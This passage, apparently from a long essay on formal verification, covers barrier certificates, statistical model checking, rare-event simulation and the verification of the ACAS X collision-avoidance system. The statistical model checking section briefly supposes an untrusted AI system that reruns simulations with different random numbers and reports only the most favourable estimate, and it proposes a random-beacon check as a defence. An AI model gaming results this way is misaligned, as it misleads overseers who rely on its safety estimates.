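ARIA's programme has moved in this direction. It first aimed for sound bounds with proof certificates, level 9 on the scale of verifiers described earlier. After public feedback, Dalrymple also accepted estimates that are only guaranteed to become correct as computation grows without limit, provided that an adversarial search looks for the worst way the unknown choices could be resolved. This is level 7, and he and his colleagues call a guarantee strong only from level 8.

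### Certificates that bound the risk

A *barrier certificate* is a function B that assigns a number to every state and proves safety without solving the system's equations. If the system has no randomness, B must be at or below a threshold in the initial states and above it in the unsafe ones, and no step may raise B past the threshold. The braking car's invariant is an example, with v² − 2b(m − x) as B and zero as the threshold.

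In a random system, B may rise in some runs, as long as its expected value after each step is no higher than its current value. Such a function is called a *supermartingale*. If B is never negative and is at least 1 in every unsafe state, the probability of ever reaching an unsafe state is at most B's initial value.

To prove this, we freeze the system as soon as it enters an unsafe state. Freezing keeps B constant, so its expected value still never rises, and after n steps it is at most the starting value B(x₀). Let p be the probability that the system has entered an unsafe state by then. B is at least 1 in those runs and at least 0 in the others, so its expected value is at least p. Therefore p ≤ B(x₀). This bound holds for every n, so it also holds for unlimited time.

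Giacobbe, Henzinger and colleagues (2026), in *Runtime Monitoring of Supermartingale Certificates*, describe a robot that starts at distance 10 from its target. On level ground, each step takes it 0.01 closer with probability 3/4 or makes it slip back by 0.01 with probability 1/4. Suppose there is a ledge five steps behind it. If d is the number of steps between the robot and the ledge, let B = (1/3)ᵈ. This equals 1 at the ledge, and its expected value after one step is

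3/4 × (1/3)ᵈ⁺¹ + 1/4 × (1/3)ᵈ⁻¹ = (1/3)ᵈ × (1/4 + 3/4) = (1/3)ᵈ

B therefore never rises in expectation, and the probability that the robot ever falls is at most (1/3)⁵ = 1/243, or about 0.4%.

The strength of the guarantee depends heavily on the choice of function. The robot's distance from the target divided by 10.05 also equals 1 at the ledge and decreases on average with every step. But its starting value is 10/10.05, so it only proves that the robot's probability of falling is at most 99.5%. A perfect certificate always exists, because the function that gives each state's true probability of failure meets all the conditions. *On the Construction of Barrier Certificate* (2025) explains that engineers look for certificates because computing that function exactly usually takes too much computation.

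For some systems, even a perfect certificate is useless over unlimited time. Suppose a robot trying to stand still on ice slides one centimetre left or right each second with equal probability, and there is a drop one metre away on either side. It will eventually fall with probability 1, so no certificate can start below 1. *Verification of Switched Stochastic Systems via Barrier Certificates* (2021) states more generally that the supermartingale condition presupposes a stable system.

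The usual remedy is to set a deadline and let the expected value of B rise by up to c per step. According to *Temporal Logic Verification of Stochastic Systems Using Barrier Certificates* (2018), the risk within T steps is at most γ + cT, where γ is the highest value of B in the initial states. For the robot on ice, let B be (k/100)², where k is its distance from the starting point in centimetres. B starts at 0 and rises by 1/10,000 per second on average, so the risk of a fall within 1,000 seconds is at most 10%, while the true risk is about 0.3%. The bound reaches 100% after 10,000 seconds.

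*Stochastic Barrier Certificates in the Presence of Dynamic Obstacles* (2026) reports that certificates that change over time gave higher proven probabilities of safety than fixed ones on every benchmark and horizon tested. The fixed certificates did especially badly over long horizons and on unstable systems. *k-Inductive and Interpolation-Inspired Barrier Certificates for Stochastic Dynamical Systems* (2025) notes that relaxing the condition on individual steps, or using a chain of several functions, can give better bounds with simpler functions.

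A certificate does not rule out the failures its bound allows. The first robot may still slip five times in a row and fall. If an engineer can't find a certificate, she learns nothing about whether the system is safe.

### Neural certificates and how to check them

The traditional way to find a certificate is to search among low-degree polynomials. The search program guarantees that an expression is never negative by writing it as a sum of squares. Mazouz, Mathiesen and colleagues (2026), in *StochasticBarrier.jl*, present a tool that does this for systems with Gaussian noise and can also use piecewise constant functions. They report that it outperformed existing tools across more than 30 case studies.

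Neural networks can represent more complicated functions. Abate (2025), in *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems*, describes a loop between a learner and a verifier. The learner trains a network on sample states and penalises every violation of the certificate's conditions. The verifier then searches all states for a violation, typically with an SMT solver, a program that looks for values satisfying a logical formula. If it finds one, the learner adds that state to its samples and retrains the network. If it proves there are none, the network is a valid certificate, regardless of how the learner found it. A learned certificate carries no guarantee until it passes this check, according to *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (2026).

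In *Policy Verification in Stochastic Dynamical Systems Using Logarithmic Neural Certificates*, Badings, Koops and colleagues (2024) verify neural networks that steer a system to a target while avoiding unsafe states. To prove a success probability of 99.9999%, an ordinary certificate must rise from at most 1 in the initial states to at least a million in the unsafe ones. Such a steep function is hard to learn and to check, so they train its logarithm, which only has to rise from 0 to about 13.8.

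Their verifier divides the state space into cells. For each cell, it computes an upper bound on the certificate's expected next value from the cell's centre, then checks that this bound is below the certificate's lowest value in the cell by a safety margin. The margin depends on the size of the cell and on how steeply the certificate, the policy and the system's response can change, so the check covers every state in the cell. If the check fails, the verifier splits the cell or returns the violation to the learner.

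| State variables | Highest success probability proved | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 99.9999% on all four benchmarks | 42 to 175 seconds |
| 3 | 99.9999% on one benchmark, 99.99% on the other | 454 and 400 seconds |
| 4 | 99.99%, in 5 of 10 attempts | up to 90 minutes |

These are strong bounds on small systems. The certificate needs no simplified model, but checking it still requires dividing the state space into cells, and the number of cells grows exponentially with dimension, as it does in abstraction. *Training with Hard Constraints* (2026) notes that SMT solvers also scale poorly with dimension.

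Extra structure can remove this obstacle. Alavi, Zamani and Jafarpour (2026), in *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity*, study *monotone* systems, in which raising a state variable or an input never lowers any variable at the next step. In their traffic model, extra cars on one stretch of road never lead to fewer cars on another. If the certificate is monotone too, its values at the lowest and highest corners of a cell bound its values throughout the cell, so a few large cells can be enough.

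They certified a traffic network with 1,000 state variables in about 9 minutes and an oscillator network with 13,659 in about 13 minutes. On a simpler series of test systems, the two methods they compared against failed to finish within 12 hours with as few as three variables.

These results are not directly comparable with those in the table, because the models contain no probabilities. The traffic network's certificate, for instance, must hold under every allowed disturbance. The method also assumes, without testing, that the system is monotone. It can treat a state as unsafe only when some quantity is too high, which rules out a tank that must neither overflow nor run dry. Alavi and colleagues reply that any system can be embedded in a larger monotone one. But the embedding typically tracks upper and lower bounds on the original state, and these may be too loose to prove safety.

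Another way to avoid the cells is to check the certificate only on random samples. According to *Training with Hard Constraints*, the conditions then hold, with high confidence, everywhere except in a small region that shrinks as the number of samples grows. But nobody knows where this region is, and the system may fail there.

### Answers that are correct up to a tolerance

An SMT solver that checks certificates has to decide formulas about real numbers. Tarski's method can always do this for polynomials, but many models also contain sines or exponentials, and no algorithm can decide every formula that uses sine over all real numbers.

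*Delta-Decidability over the Reals* (Gao, Avigad and Clarke, 2012) avoids this by limiting every variable to a bounded range and allowing a tolerance δ, which can be any positive fraction. Its algorithm always stops and shows either that the statement is true or that a slightly stricter version, which demands an extra margin of δ, is false.

Suppose a tank is 40 centimetres deep and its level after t minutes is 39 + sin t. The statement is that the level never exceeds 40 during the first ten minutes. With δ = 0.01, the algorithm must return one of these answers:

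- **Safe:** the level never exceeds 40.
- **Nearly unsafe:** at some moment the level is above 39.99.

Here the level touches 40 centimetres without exceeding it, so both statements are true and the algorithm may return either. Only the first would be true for a tank 41 centimetres deep, and only the second for a tank 39.5 centimetres deep.

The tolerance matters because a program can calculate the level to any number of digits but may never be able to tell whether it is exactly 40 or slightly above. With a tolerance, the program doesn't have to distinguish the two. The level changes by at most 1 centimetre a minute, so if the program checks it every 0.005 minutes, every level in between is within 0.0025 of the nearest checked level. If every checked level is at most 39.995, the tank is safe. Otherwise, the level comes within 0.01 of overflowing. For a range of ten minutes, 2,001 checks are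 enough.

An engineer can ask in the same way whether a hybrid system fails within an hour and ten jumps, if its variables have bounded ranges and a program can compute the motion to any precision. But a grid with 2,001 points for each of six variables would have about 6 × 10¹⁹ points. Practical solvers try to rule out whole ranges at once, though this doesn't always help enough. *Descriptive Control Theory* (2014) presents one such solver, dReal, which also produces proofs that an interactive theorem prover can check.

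The answer "safe" is an ordinary, exact proof, but it cannot exclude a failure after the deadline, after the last permitted jump or outside the permitted ranges. The answer "nearly unsafe" may be a false alarm, and in the loop between learner and verifier, false alarms cause extra rounds of training. The engineer can repeat the check with a smaller δ, but if the system is exactly on the boundary, no positive δ is guaranteed to give a conclusive answer.

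Researchers have disagreed about whether imprecision makes reachability decidable more generally. The two-counter construction for hybrid automata depends on ever finer clock readings. If readings can be wrong by 0.001, the automaton can't distinguish a count of 12 from a count of 13. In 1999, Martin Fränzle used this kind of argument to propose a method for checking safety that fails only on systems that are safe only if there is no noise at all, which he considered unlikely to occur in practice.

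However, Henzinger and Raskin proved a year later that reachability for rectangular automata remains undecidable under a definition that ignores isolated, perfectly precise runs. The two results are compatible because they treat imprecision differently. If the amount of noise is fixed and the variables are bounded, the automaton has only a limited number of distinguishable states and can't store arbitrarily large counts. If the permitted errors have no minimum size, a longer computation can rely on smaller errors.

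Adding probabilities to a model does not by itself make reachability decidable, since qualitative reachability is undecidable for stochastic hybrid systems. Noise helps only under specific assumptions about its size and the range of the variables. Even then, there may be far too many distinguishable states to search.

### Estimates from random runs

Statistical model checking requires only that a computer can simulate the model. The computer runs the simulation many times and reports the fraction of runs that fail, with a margin of error. This avoids state explosion because the computer never has to list the states. The method works for the truck fleet with 19 fields per truck as well as for a single tank.

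Hoeffding's inequality gives a sufficient number of runs. After n independent runs, the probability that the observed share of failures differs from the true probability by at least ε is at most

2e^(−2nε²)

For an error of 0.01 at 95% confidence, this must be at most 0.05, so

n ≥ ln(40) / (2 × 0.01²) ≈ 18,444.4

which means that 18,445 runs are enough. The number of state variables does not appear in the formula. Raising the confidence to 99% takes 26,492 runs, but reducing the error to 0.001 takes about 1.8 million, because dividing the error by ten multiplies the runs by a hundred.

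At 95% confidence, up to one in twenty samples may give an estimate outside the margin. An untrusted AI system running the simulation could exploit this by trying 20 sets of random numbers and reporting the most favourable result. The chance that at least one of the 20 is misleading may be as high as 64%. Dalrymple suggests having a checker confirm that the random numbers match a verifiable random beacon, a public source that the system can't choose or influence.

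Sampling also needs a model in which everything unknown has a probability. Suppose a simulation of the three-state tank starts with the tank high and flips a fair coin for every unknown choice. It would estimate the probability of an overflow within 100 steps at about 22%, although the household on holiday faces 63%. More runs would only make that estimate more precise. An adversarial search might find the holiday household, but unless the search is exhaustive, it can't rule out a household with a higher risk.

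An error of 0.01 is also far too large when failures are catastrophic. If the true probability of failure is p, the chance of no failures in n runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives n ≈ 3/p, the *rule of three*. To rule out a risk above one in a billion at 95% confidence, an engineer needs about 3 billion runs without a failure. At one second per run, that takes about 95 years on one processor, or about 35 days on a thousand. One failure among the 3 billion would raise the bound to about 1.6 in a billion.

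### Making rare events less rare

*Tools at the Frontiers of Quantitative Verification* (2024) gives failure probabilities from 10⁻³ down to 10⁻²⁰ or lower for highly reliable systems. Exhaustive model checking has no special difficulty with rare events, but it suffers from state explosion, so researchers have tried to make simulation more efficient. In *importance sampling*, they change the model so that failures happen more often, and give each failure a smaller weight to compensate.

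*Importance splitting* leaves the model unchanged and divides the path to failure into stages. Suppose two aircraft must pass through nine levels of increasing closeness, the ninth being a collision, and have a 1 in 10 chance of reaching each level from the one before. The collision probability is then 10⁻⁹. The engineer simulates 1,000 runs from the start, and about 100 reach the first level. She saves their states there, starts 1,000 new runs from those states, and repeats the process at each level. She then estimates the collision probability by multiplying together the share of runs that succeeded at each of the nine stages.

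In the ideal case, where every state saved at a level has the same chance of reaching the next, 9,000 short runs give an estimate with a typical error of just under 30%. Plain simulation would need about 12 billion complete runs for the same relative precision.

*Interacting-particle* methods do this with a population of simulated systems, or particles. After each stage, they replace the particles that did not reach the next level with copies of those that did. A copy can continue from a saved state because the model's future depends only on its current state. HASH points out in the Ink & Switch note that SDCPNs have this property, even when the moment of copying is random, and that these methods can therefore be used on them to estimate probabilities such as 10⁻⁹.

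The saving depends on choosing levels that reflect the real routes to failure. *Rare Event Simulation for non-Markovian repairable Fault Trees* (2019) describes this choice as highly nontrivial. Suppose one flight in a million takes off with a software fault that later steers it into another aircraft. The true risk is then about a thousand times higher than the estimate of 10⁻⁹. But 1,000 runs from the start have only a 0.1% chance of including the fault, and the later stages cannot introduce it. The estimate would be correct when averaged over many repetitions of the whole study, but a single study would almost certainly miss the fault and report a risk far too low. By comparison, 3 billion plain runs would include the fault about 3,000 times.

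Timing can cause the same problem. *Time-Sensitive Importance Splitting* (2025) finds that earlier automatic methods for choosing levels are ineffective when a failure is rare because it depends on an unlikely delay. It proposes levels that depend on the current values of the model's timers. The statistical guarantee may also be weaker, because the confidence intervals in *A Taxonomy of Distance Metrics for Time-Sensitive Importance Splitting* (2026) may hold only asymptotically, as the number of runs grows, whereas the rule of three is valid for any number of runs. An engineer who has never seen the rare failure has little evidence of how many runs are needed for the intervals to be reliable.

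## The case for layered models: ACAS X collision avoidance

A project can also describe one system in several independent models, each in a formalism chosen for its purpose. ACAS X, which warns pilots of an imminent mid-air collision and advises them how to avoid it, is a well-documented example. Its designers computed the advice from a coarse probabilistic model because a computer can optimise such a model. Verification researchers then checked the advice against a separate dL model that describes the aircraft's motion more accurately but contains no probabilities. Other researchers compressed the tables of a related version into neural networks and analysed the networks with solvers for linear arithmetic.

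The argument for layers is that no single formalism would have handled all three jobs. Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016) explain in *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories* that the system's main table divides a five-dimensional space into 29,212,664 regions, which makes direct verification as a hybrid system intractable. An independent model also protects against shared mistakes, because a verifier that reuses the designers' model repeats any errors in it. But somebody has to connect the layers, and a proof about one layer applies to another only as far as the connection holds.

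### What ACAS X does

In the 1970s, after a series of mid-air collisions, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) began to develop TCAS, the collision avoidance system that large passenger aircraft must now carry. TCAS has prevented many collisions, but in 2002 two aircraft collided over Überlingen, Germany, after TCAS and an air traffic controller gave conflicting instructions. The FAA started ACAS X as a complete redesign for more crowded skies and uncrewed aircraft.

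ACAS X has several variants. The dL proofs below concern ACAS Xa, which is for normal operations of crewed aircraft. ACAS Xo adds modes for special operations, such as approaches to closely spaced parallel runways. ACAS Xu is for uncrewed aircraft and can also advise turns.

ACAS Xa gives only vertical advice. It has 16 advisories for encounters with a single intruder, each of which sets a limit on the aircraft's vertical speed, such as "climb at 1,500 feet a minute or more" or "do not climb". If no action is necessary, it outputs "clear of conflict". It should prevent *near mid-air collisions*, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet (about 150 metres) horizontally and 100 feet (30 metres) vertically of each other. It should also interrupt pilots as little as possible, since they may start to ignore a system that warns them too often.

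### A table of scores

The designers modelled an encounter as a Markov decision process. A state contains the intruder's relative position and speed, the vertical speeds of both aircraft, the last advisory, and whether the pilot seems to be following it. The model gives the probabilities that the aircraft climb, descend or turn. It assigns a large penalty to a near mid-air collision and a small one to an advisory.

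A computer finds the best advisory for each state by dynamic programming. It starts with the final moments of an encounter, where the outcome is clear, and works backwards one step at a time. For each state and advisory, it adds the immediate cost to the expected cost of acting optimally from the next state onwards.

As an invented example, suppose the penalty is 10,000 points for a collision and 10 for an advisory. In one state, the probability of a collision is 1/500 without an advisory and 1/5,000 with one. The average penalty is then 20 points without an advisory and 12 with one, so the system issues it. If the aircraft are further apart, a later advisory can still help, so the average penalty for waiting may be only 5 points, and the system waits. Following the table therefore leaves a small risk of collision in exchange for fewer interruptions.

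Run 13, a version of ACAS X, has 648,591,384,375 combinations of grid values. ACAS X avoids storing scores for all of them by using two tables. It first uses a table with 698,819 points to estimate the time until the aircraft are close from the horizontal distance, speed and angle. It then combines this time with the vertical data and the last advisory in a table with 38,053,125 points. ACAS X interpolates between grid points.

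The sensors are noisy, so the full problem is a POMDP, and a model of this size is too large to solve exactly. The designers instead optimised the table as if the state were known exactly. In flight, ACAS X represents its uncertainty as a weighted set of possible states, looks up the advisory scores for each, and picks the advisory with the best weighted average. This shortcut, known as QMDP, amounts to assuming that all uncertainty will disappear after the next action.

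In the tiger example, QMDP values listening at 9 points because listening loses 1 point and QMDP assumes the decision-maker will then know which door to open for 10. Opening a door now is worth 110p − 100, where p is the probability that the door is safe. This is more than 9 only if p is above about 0.991, so QMDP listens until one side leads by three signals. This rule is also the best of the four controllers in the earlier table. But QMDP gives no value to information. If the decision-maker could also wait without losing points or learning anything, QMDP would wait forever, because it always assumes the tiger's position will be known one step later. This weakness probably matters less for ACAS X, because its sensors keep reporting no matter which advisory the pilot receives.

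### Where a climb advisory is safe

Optimising the average cost does not guarantee safety in a particular encounter. Jeannin and colleagues therefore worked out the positions and speeds for which a given advisory prevents a near mid-air collision, no matter how the pilot complies with it. They call this set the advisory's *safe region*.

In the simplest case, the aircraft approach head-on and the pilot reacts immediately. The advisory is to climb at u feet a second or more. The model assumes that she accelerates upwards at a or more until she reaches this rate, and then climbs at least that fast. If her climb rate is v when the advisory arrives, the lowest path she can fly has height

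- vt + at²/2 while t ≤ (u − v)/a
- ut − (u − v)²/(2a) after that

Let r be the horizontal distance, s the closing speed and h the intruder's height above her aircraft at the start. If the intruder is climbing or descending steadily, u and v are measured relative to the intruder. The aircraft are within 500 feet horizontally whenever |r − st| ≤ 500. The advisory is safe if the intruder is more than 100 feet below the lowest path at every such time t.

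If she is not descending when the advisory arrives, her height never falls, so only the moment when the 500-foot period begins matters. This is t = (r − 500)/s. If she has reached the advised rate by then, the condition is

h < u(r − 500)/s − (u − v)²/(2a) − 100

Suppose both aircraft are flying level, 5,500 feet apart, and closing at 500 feet a second. They come within 500 feet of each other after 10 seconds. The advised climb rate of 1,500 feet a minute is 25 feet a second, and the assumed acceleration is a quarter of gravity, about 8 feet per second squared. The lowest path the advisory allows gains 211 feet in that time, so the advisory is safe if the intruder is less than about 111 feet above the pilot's present altitude. An intruder 400 feet above is outside the safe region because the advisory also permits a faster climb that would hit it, even though the lowest path would pass beneath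 it.

If the aircraft is descending at first, it loses height before it gains any, and the lowest point of its path may matter most. Covering all the advisories takes six cases.

The same method works for encounters that are not head-on, as long as neither aircraft turns. If the intruder's path relative to the other aircraft passes n feet to one side, one can treat the encounter as head-on and replace the 500-foot radius with √(500² − n²). For a path 300 feet to the side, the new radius is 400 feet.

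### Proof and pilot delay

The dL model is a loop. In each round, ACAS X keeps its advisory or chooses a new one that passes the safe-region test. The pilot then picks any acceleration, and the aircraft fly for as long as she complies. The safe region is the loop invariant because a pilot who complies stays on or above the lowest path, so an intruder safely below that path stays safely below her.

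Jeannin and colleagues wrote the region in two forms. The *implicit* form contains "for all times t" and suits the proof. The *explicit* form contains only arithmetic and comparisons, so a computer can evaluate it quickly for billions of states. Quantifier elimination could in theory turn the implicit form into the explicit one, but not in a reasonable time, so the team derived the explicit form by hand from the geometry and proved in KeYmaera X that the two are equivalent. They had first proved safety directly from the explicit form, which was much harder.

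Most of the effort went into simplifying arithmetic with 18 variables. *Automating Geometric Proofs of Collision Avoidance with Active Corners* (2022) estimates the human work at hundreds of hours. It presents a method that derives the explicit region automatically from the aircraft's path. *Refactoring-as-Propositions* (2026) uses the ACAS X model to show how a safety proof for the implicit form carries over to the explicit one.

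Pilots need time to react, so the specification assumes that they respond to an advisory within five seconds and then accelerate at a quarter of gravity or more. For advisories that strengthen an earlier one, it assumes three seconds and a third of gravity. During the delay, the pilot may accelerate in the wrong direction, so the proof covers any vertical acceleration up to a set limit.

Suppose the pilot in the example reacts after three seconds and may until then accelerate downwards at a third of gravity. In the worst case, she is about 76 feet below her starting altitude when the aircraft come within 500 feet. The climb advisory is then safe only if the intruder is more than about 176 feet below her starting altitude. In the original example, the intruder only had to be less than 111 feet above it.

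The theorem also assumes that the intruder never turns or changes its vertical speed, that the pilot's own aircraft keeps a constant horizontal velocity, and that ACAS X knows every position and speed exactly. Jeannin and colleagues defend the straight paths by arguing that most aircraft fly straight most of the time. But an aircraft may well turn or level off during an encounter, and the theorem does not cover those cases.

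### Comparing the table with the theorem

To apply the theorem to the table, somebody must check whether the table's advice stays within the safe regions. This check is quick for each state because the theorem already covers all the future paths.

In a first comparison, Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues examined 4,461,600 head-on states in run 12 of ACAS X, the July 2014 version. Of these, 44,306 were outside the safe region for the advisory the system gave. They report this as 1.2%, but their counts give 1.0%. In 11,524 of the 44,306 states, the intruder was already too close for any advisory to help. In the other 32,782, a different advisory would have been safe.

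A much larger comparison followed with run 13. Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2015), in *Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, report results for all 648,591,384,375 grid states. They count a state as a counterexample if the table's advice fails the test and another advisory would pass:

| Assumed pilot delay | Counterexamples | Share of all states |
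|---|---|---|
| None | 15,639,730,729 | 2.4% |
| 3 seconds | 15,160,434,734 | 2.3% |

The remaining 97.7% in the second row includes states in which no advisory passes, so it is not the share proved safe. Jeannin and colleagues (2016) count 10 to 13 billion such states, depending on the assumed delay and acceleration. They again find about 15 billion counterexamples, but write that this check covered only the roughly 196 billion states in which no advisory was in force, which makes counterexamples nearly 8% of the states checked.

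One counterexample begins with the aircraft 4,000 feet apart horizontally and closing at 180 feet a second. The intruder is 1,200 feet higher and descending at 3,000 feet a minute, while the pilot's aircraft is climbing at the same rate. If both continued this way, they would reach the same altitude after 12 seconds, while still 1,840 feet apart horizontally, and would be about 1,000 feet apart vertically when they met. But the table's advice is "do not climb". If the pilot levels off at once, the aircraft pass within 67 feet of each other vertically, because the intruder descends to her altitude just as they meet.

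The designers traced this mainly to inaccurate estimates of the time until the aircraft meet, and began to improve that part of the system. The proof therefore led to at least one change in the design. Ordinary testing could find some of the same faults, since the designers had already found a similar case with simulations.

Other counterexamples depend on less likely behaviour. In one, the intruder is 150 feet above and 650 feet away. The pilot is already climbing and increases her climb rate to 5,000 feet a minute during the three-second delay before obeying "do not climb". In another, the system issues no alert while an intruder 1,000 feet above and almost overhead descends at 3,000 feet a minute.

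### Advice that can still be corrected

The designers regarded many counterexamples as false alarms. ACAS X often starts with a mild advisory and strengthens it if necessary, but the theorem required each advisory to be safe if the pilot followed it forever. When the team tested many counterexamples in the full system, later advisories resolved a large number of them, though not all.

Jeannin and colleagues therefore define *safeable* advice, which is safe now or can still be made safe by a later advisory. To test it, they calculate the highest and lowest positions the aircraft could reach before the pilot responds to a second advisory. Advice passes if the strongest climb or the strongest descent from those positions would avoid the intruder.

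With this definition, the number of counterexamples fell from about 15 billion to between 32 and 899 million, depending on the assumed delay and acceleration, or at most 0.14% of all the states. In one counterexample, both aircraft are descending, and the intruder is 300 feet higher and descending 1,000 feet a minute faster. ACAS X advises the pilot to maintain the descent, although "Do not descend" would be safeable. If she takes five seconds to respond, and another two to start following a second advisory, no later advisory is sure to prevent a near mid-air collision.

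These cases deserve more attention, but not all are dangerous. The test checks for one follow-up that works for every path the pilot might have flown, whereas ACAS X can detect which path she actually took and choose accordingly. The team gave the designers short encounters built from these cases for stress testing.

Jeannin and colleagues call the comparison a thorough test rather than a verification, because it covers only grid points. Between those points, interpolation can produce advice that neither neighbouring point would give. Suppose advisory A scores 10 at one point and 0 at the next, B scores 0 and 10, and C scores 6 at both. Halfway between, A and B each score 5 and C still scores 6, so the system chooses C although it is best at neither point. The comparison also omits the corrections that ACAS X makes in flight, for example near the ground or when both aircraft carry the system.

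A final check in the aircraft could cover the states between grid points. It would test the chosen advisory against the safe region for the current state and replace any advisory that failed. Jeannin and colleagues discussed this check with the designers, along with two ways to lower the scores of unsafe advisories. The check would give a strong guarantee whenever the model's assumptions hold. But it would have to rely on estimated positions, might interrupt pilots more often, and would not help in states where no advisory passes.

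### Letting both aircraft act

The assumption that the intruder flies straight is the hardest to accept, since its pilot is also trying to avoid a collision and may maneuver in the wrong direction. *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer, 2021) models the encounter as a game, using an extension of dL in which two players make separate choices. A formula can then state that one player has a strategy that succeeds whatever the other does.

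In the main vertical model, the intruder can accelerate vertically at up to c and change its acceleration any number of times. ACAS X tracks the intruder's position and speed but not its acceleration, so the pilot must choose without knowing it. If the original theorem requires acceleration a, her winning strategy is to accelerate at a + c. For example, if a is a quarter of gravity and c is an eighth, she must accelerate at three eighths of gravity. The aircraft then separate at least as fast as in the original theorem, so its safe region still applies.

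The intruder may have no acceleration limit that the pilot's aircraft can match, in which case the theorem does not apply. The pilot's strategy also requires her to keep accelerating at c even after she reaches the target rate of separation, in case the intruder does the same, and no airliner can do that for long.

The game theorem is also weaker in one respect, because it shows only that the pilot has some way to avoid the collision, while the earlier theorem covers every way of complying with the advisory. An advisory such as "climb at 1,500 feet a minute or more" does not tell her to accelerate at a + c.

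A third model lets the intruder change the horizontal closing speed, within a limit and without turning back. The intruder could then arrive when the pilot's aircraft is lowest, so the safe region has to hold for every permitted closing speed.

Cleaveland and colleagues proved seven models in KeYmaera X:

| Advice must be safe | Intruder may change | Proof steps written | Time to check the proof |
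|---|---|---|---|
| Forever | Nothing | 163 | 18 seconds |
| Forever | Vertical speed | 196 | 35 seconds |
| Forever | Closing speed | 242 | 35 seconds |
| For a limited time | Nothing | 540 | 112 seconds |
| For a limited time | Vertical speed | 724 | 319 seconds |
| Until a safe follow-up | Nothing | 3,402 | 30 minutes |
| Until a safe follow-up | Vertical speed | 2,782 | 23 minutes |

Allowing follow-up advisories added far more work than allowing the intruder to manoeuvre. Cleaveland and colleagues caution that the figures also depend on each proof's design. They had not yet combined follow-up advisories with horizontal manoeuvres, and they did not repeat the comparison with the table.

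### Simulation, flight tests and the standard

None of these theorems gives the probability of a collision in real traffic. The FAA's developers and their partners estimate it by simulating large numbers of encounters, some taken from recorded flights. Simulations can include sensor noise and turns, which the dL comparison leaves out. But the results depend on how well the simulated encounters represent future traffic.

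Other researchers search for failures more directly. Cleaveland and colleagues describe a stress-testing method that looks for encounters in which TCAS avoids a near mid-air collision and ACAS X does not. They also discuss work by Christian von Essen and Dimitra Giannakopoulou, who applied probabilistic model checking to a decision process similar to the one the designers used. Their analysis gives probabilities for the whole model, but it models motion as coarsely as the designers did, and each new version requires a new analysis.

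Flight tests can show whether the sensors, displays and crews work together as expected, but only in a small number of planned encounters. In 2018, RTCA published the standard for ACAS Xa and Xo, which sets out the algorithms and the tests that equipment must pass. Meeting the standard is evidence that a manufacturer has built the intended system, but it does not prove that the system's advice is always safe.

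### From tables to neural networks

The third layer concerns ACAS Xu. Kyle Julian and Mykel Kochenderfer trained neural networks to approximate its table because networks need much less storage. This compression creates a new gap, since a network may give different advice from the original table.

Each neuron in these networks computes a weighted sum of its inputs, then outputs that sum or zero, whichever is larger. This function is called a ReLU. Once we know which neurons output zero, the network is a linear function, and linear programming can settle many questions about it.

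Suppose a toy network scores an alert as max(0, 10 − d), where d is the distance to the intruder, and always scores silence as 2. We want to prove that it stays silent when d is at least 9. If the neuron is on, the alert scores 10 − d, which is at most 1. If it is off, the alert scores 0. Silence scores higher in both cases. With n neurons there are up to 2ⁿ cases, and each ACAS Xu network has 300 neurons, so there are too many cases to check one by one.

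Guy Katz and colleagues published Reluplex, the first practical method for proving properties of these networks, in 2017. It extends the simplex method for linear programming and splits a neuron into two cases only when it has to. When it finishes, it returns either a proof that the property holds or an input that violates it. Genin, Papusha and colleagues report in *Formal Verification of Neural Network Controllers for Collision-Free Flight* that this line of work has verified about 50 properties. One is that the network does not issue an alert if the intruder is distant and much slower. The networks and their properties have since become a standard benchmark for neural-network verifiers.

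The benchmark properties concern one decision at a time, but whether aircraft collide depends on a sequence of decisions, each of which changes the situation for the next. Genin and colleagues list this cumulative effect among the main challenges, along with the size of the state space and the opacity of the networks, and ask whether verifying the whole system is possible even in principle.

*Closed-loop* verification addresses this by analysing the network and the aircraft's motion together. The verifier starts with a set of possible positions, finds every advisory the network could give there, computes where the aircraft could be when the network next gives an advisory, and repeats the process. Each round usually overestimates the set a little, so after many rounds it may include collisions that can't actually happen. As with abstraction, splitting the set into smaller pieces reduces this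 error but takes more computation.

With the dL approach, a verifier might not have to follow the loop. If it could prove that the network always chooses an advisory inside its safe region, the invariant would cover all later decisions. But the regions above are for vertical advice, while these networks choose turns. Cleaveland and colleagues add that the solvers used for neural networks need linear constraints, and the boundaries of the safe regions are partly parabolas. Straight lines could enclose the parabolas, but the check would then reject some safe advice.

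In 2022, Stanley Bak and Hoang-Dung Tran analysed an early prototype of the ACAS Xu networks in closed loop. They assumed perfect sensors, aircraft that follow turn advice immediately and an intruder that flies straight. They divided the states into cells and searched backwards from collisions, using smaller cells whenever the proof failed. They found encounters in which the original networks steer the aircraft into a collision. These collisions show that the prototype was unsafe even under favourable assumptions, although a proof of safety under the same assumptions would have left many real encounters uncovered.

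## The case for readability

People who put readability first argue that a proof is useful only to the extent that people can tell whether the model and the specification match what was intended. They would therefore choose a language that the people who have to check this can read. The ACAS X proofs, for example, assume that an intruder flies in a straight line. Any pilot can dispute that assumption, but pilots might never have noticed it if it had appeared only as a missing term in a differential equation.

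Dalrymple wants AI systems to help draft world models and teams of people to audit them. The experts supervising this work would know about epidemics or power grids but need not be mathematicians, so Dalrymple requires the language to be readable.

An auditor might have to read the proof, the model or the specification. Each takes a different skill, and only the proof can be left entirely to a machine.

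### Reading the proof

In 1979, Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis published *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs*, probably the best-known attack on program verification. They argued that mathematicians come to trust a theorem only after colleagues have read the proof, simplified it and used the result elsewhere, which exposes many mistakes. A proof about a program gets no such attention, because it is long, shallow and tedious. They imagined a programmer who submits a 300-line program to a verifier and gets back a 20,000-line proof and the message "VERIFIED". They saw little reason to trust that message, because nobody would read the proof.

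The usual reply is that a small program, like the core of KeYmaera X, can check the proof. Dalrymple also wants the checker to be formally verified. This reply has become much stronger since 1979. The social process failed for Thomas Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres. Referees spent years on the proof and could not confirm all of it. The Flyspeck project then rewrote it so that software could check every step.

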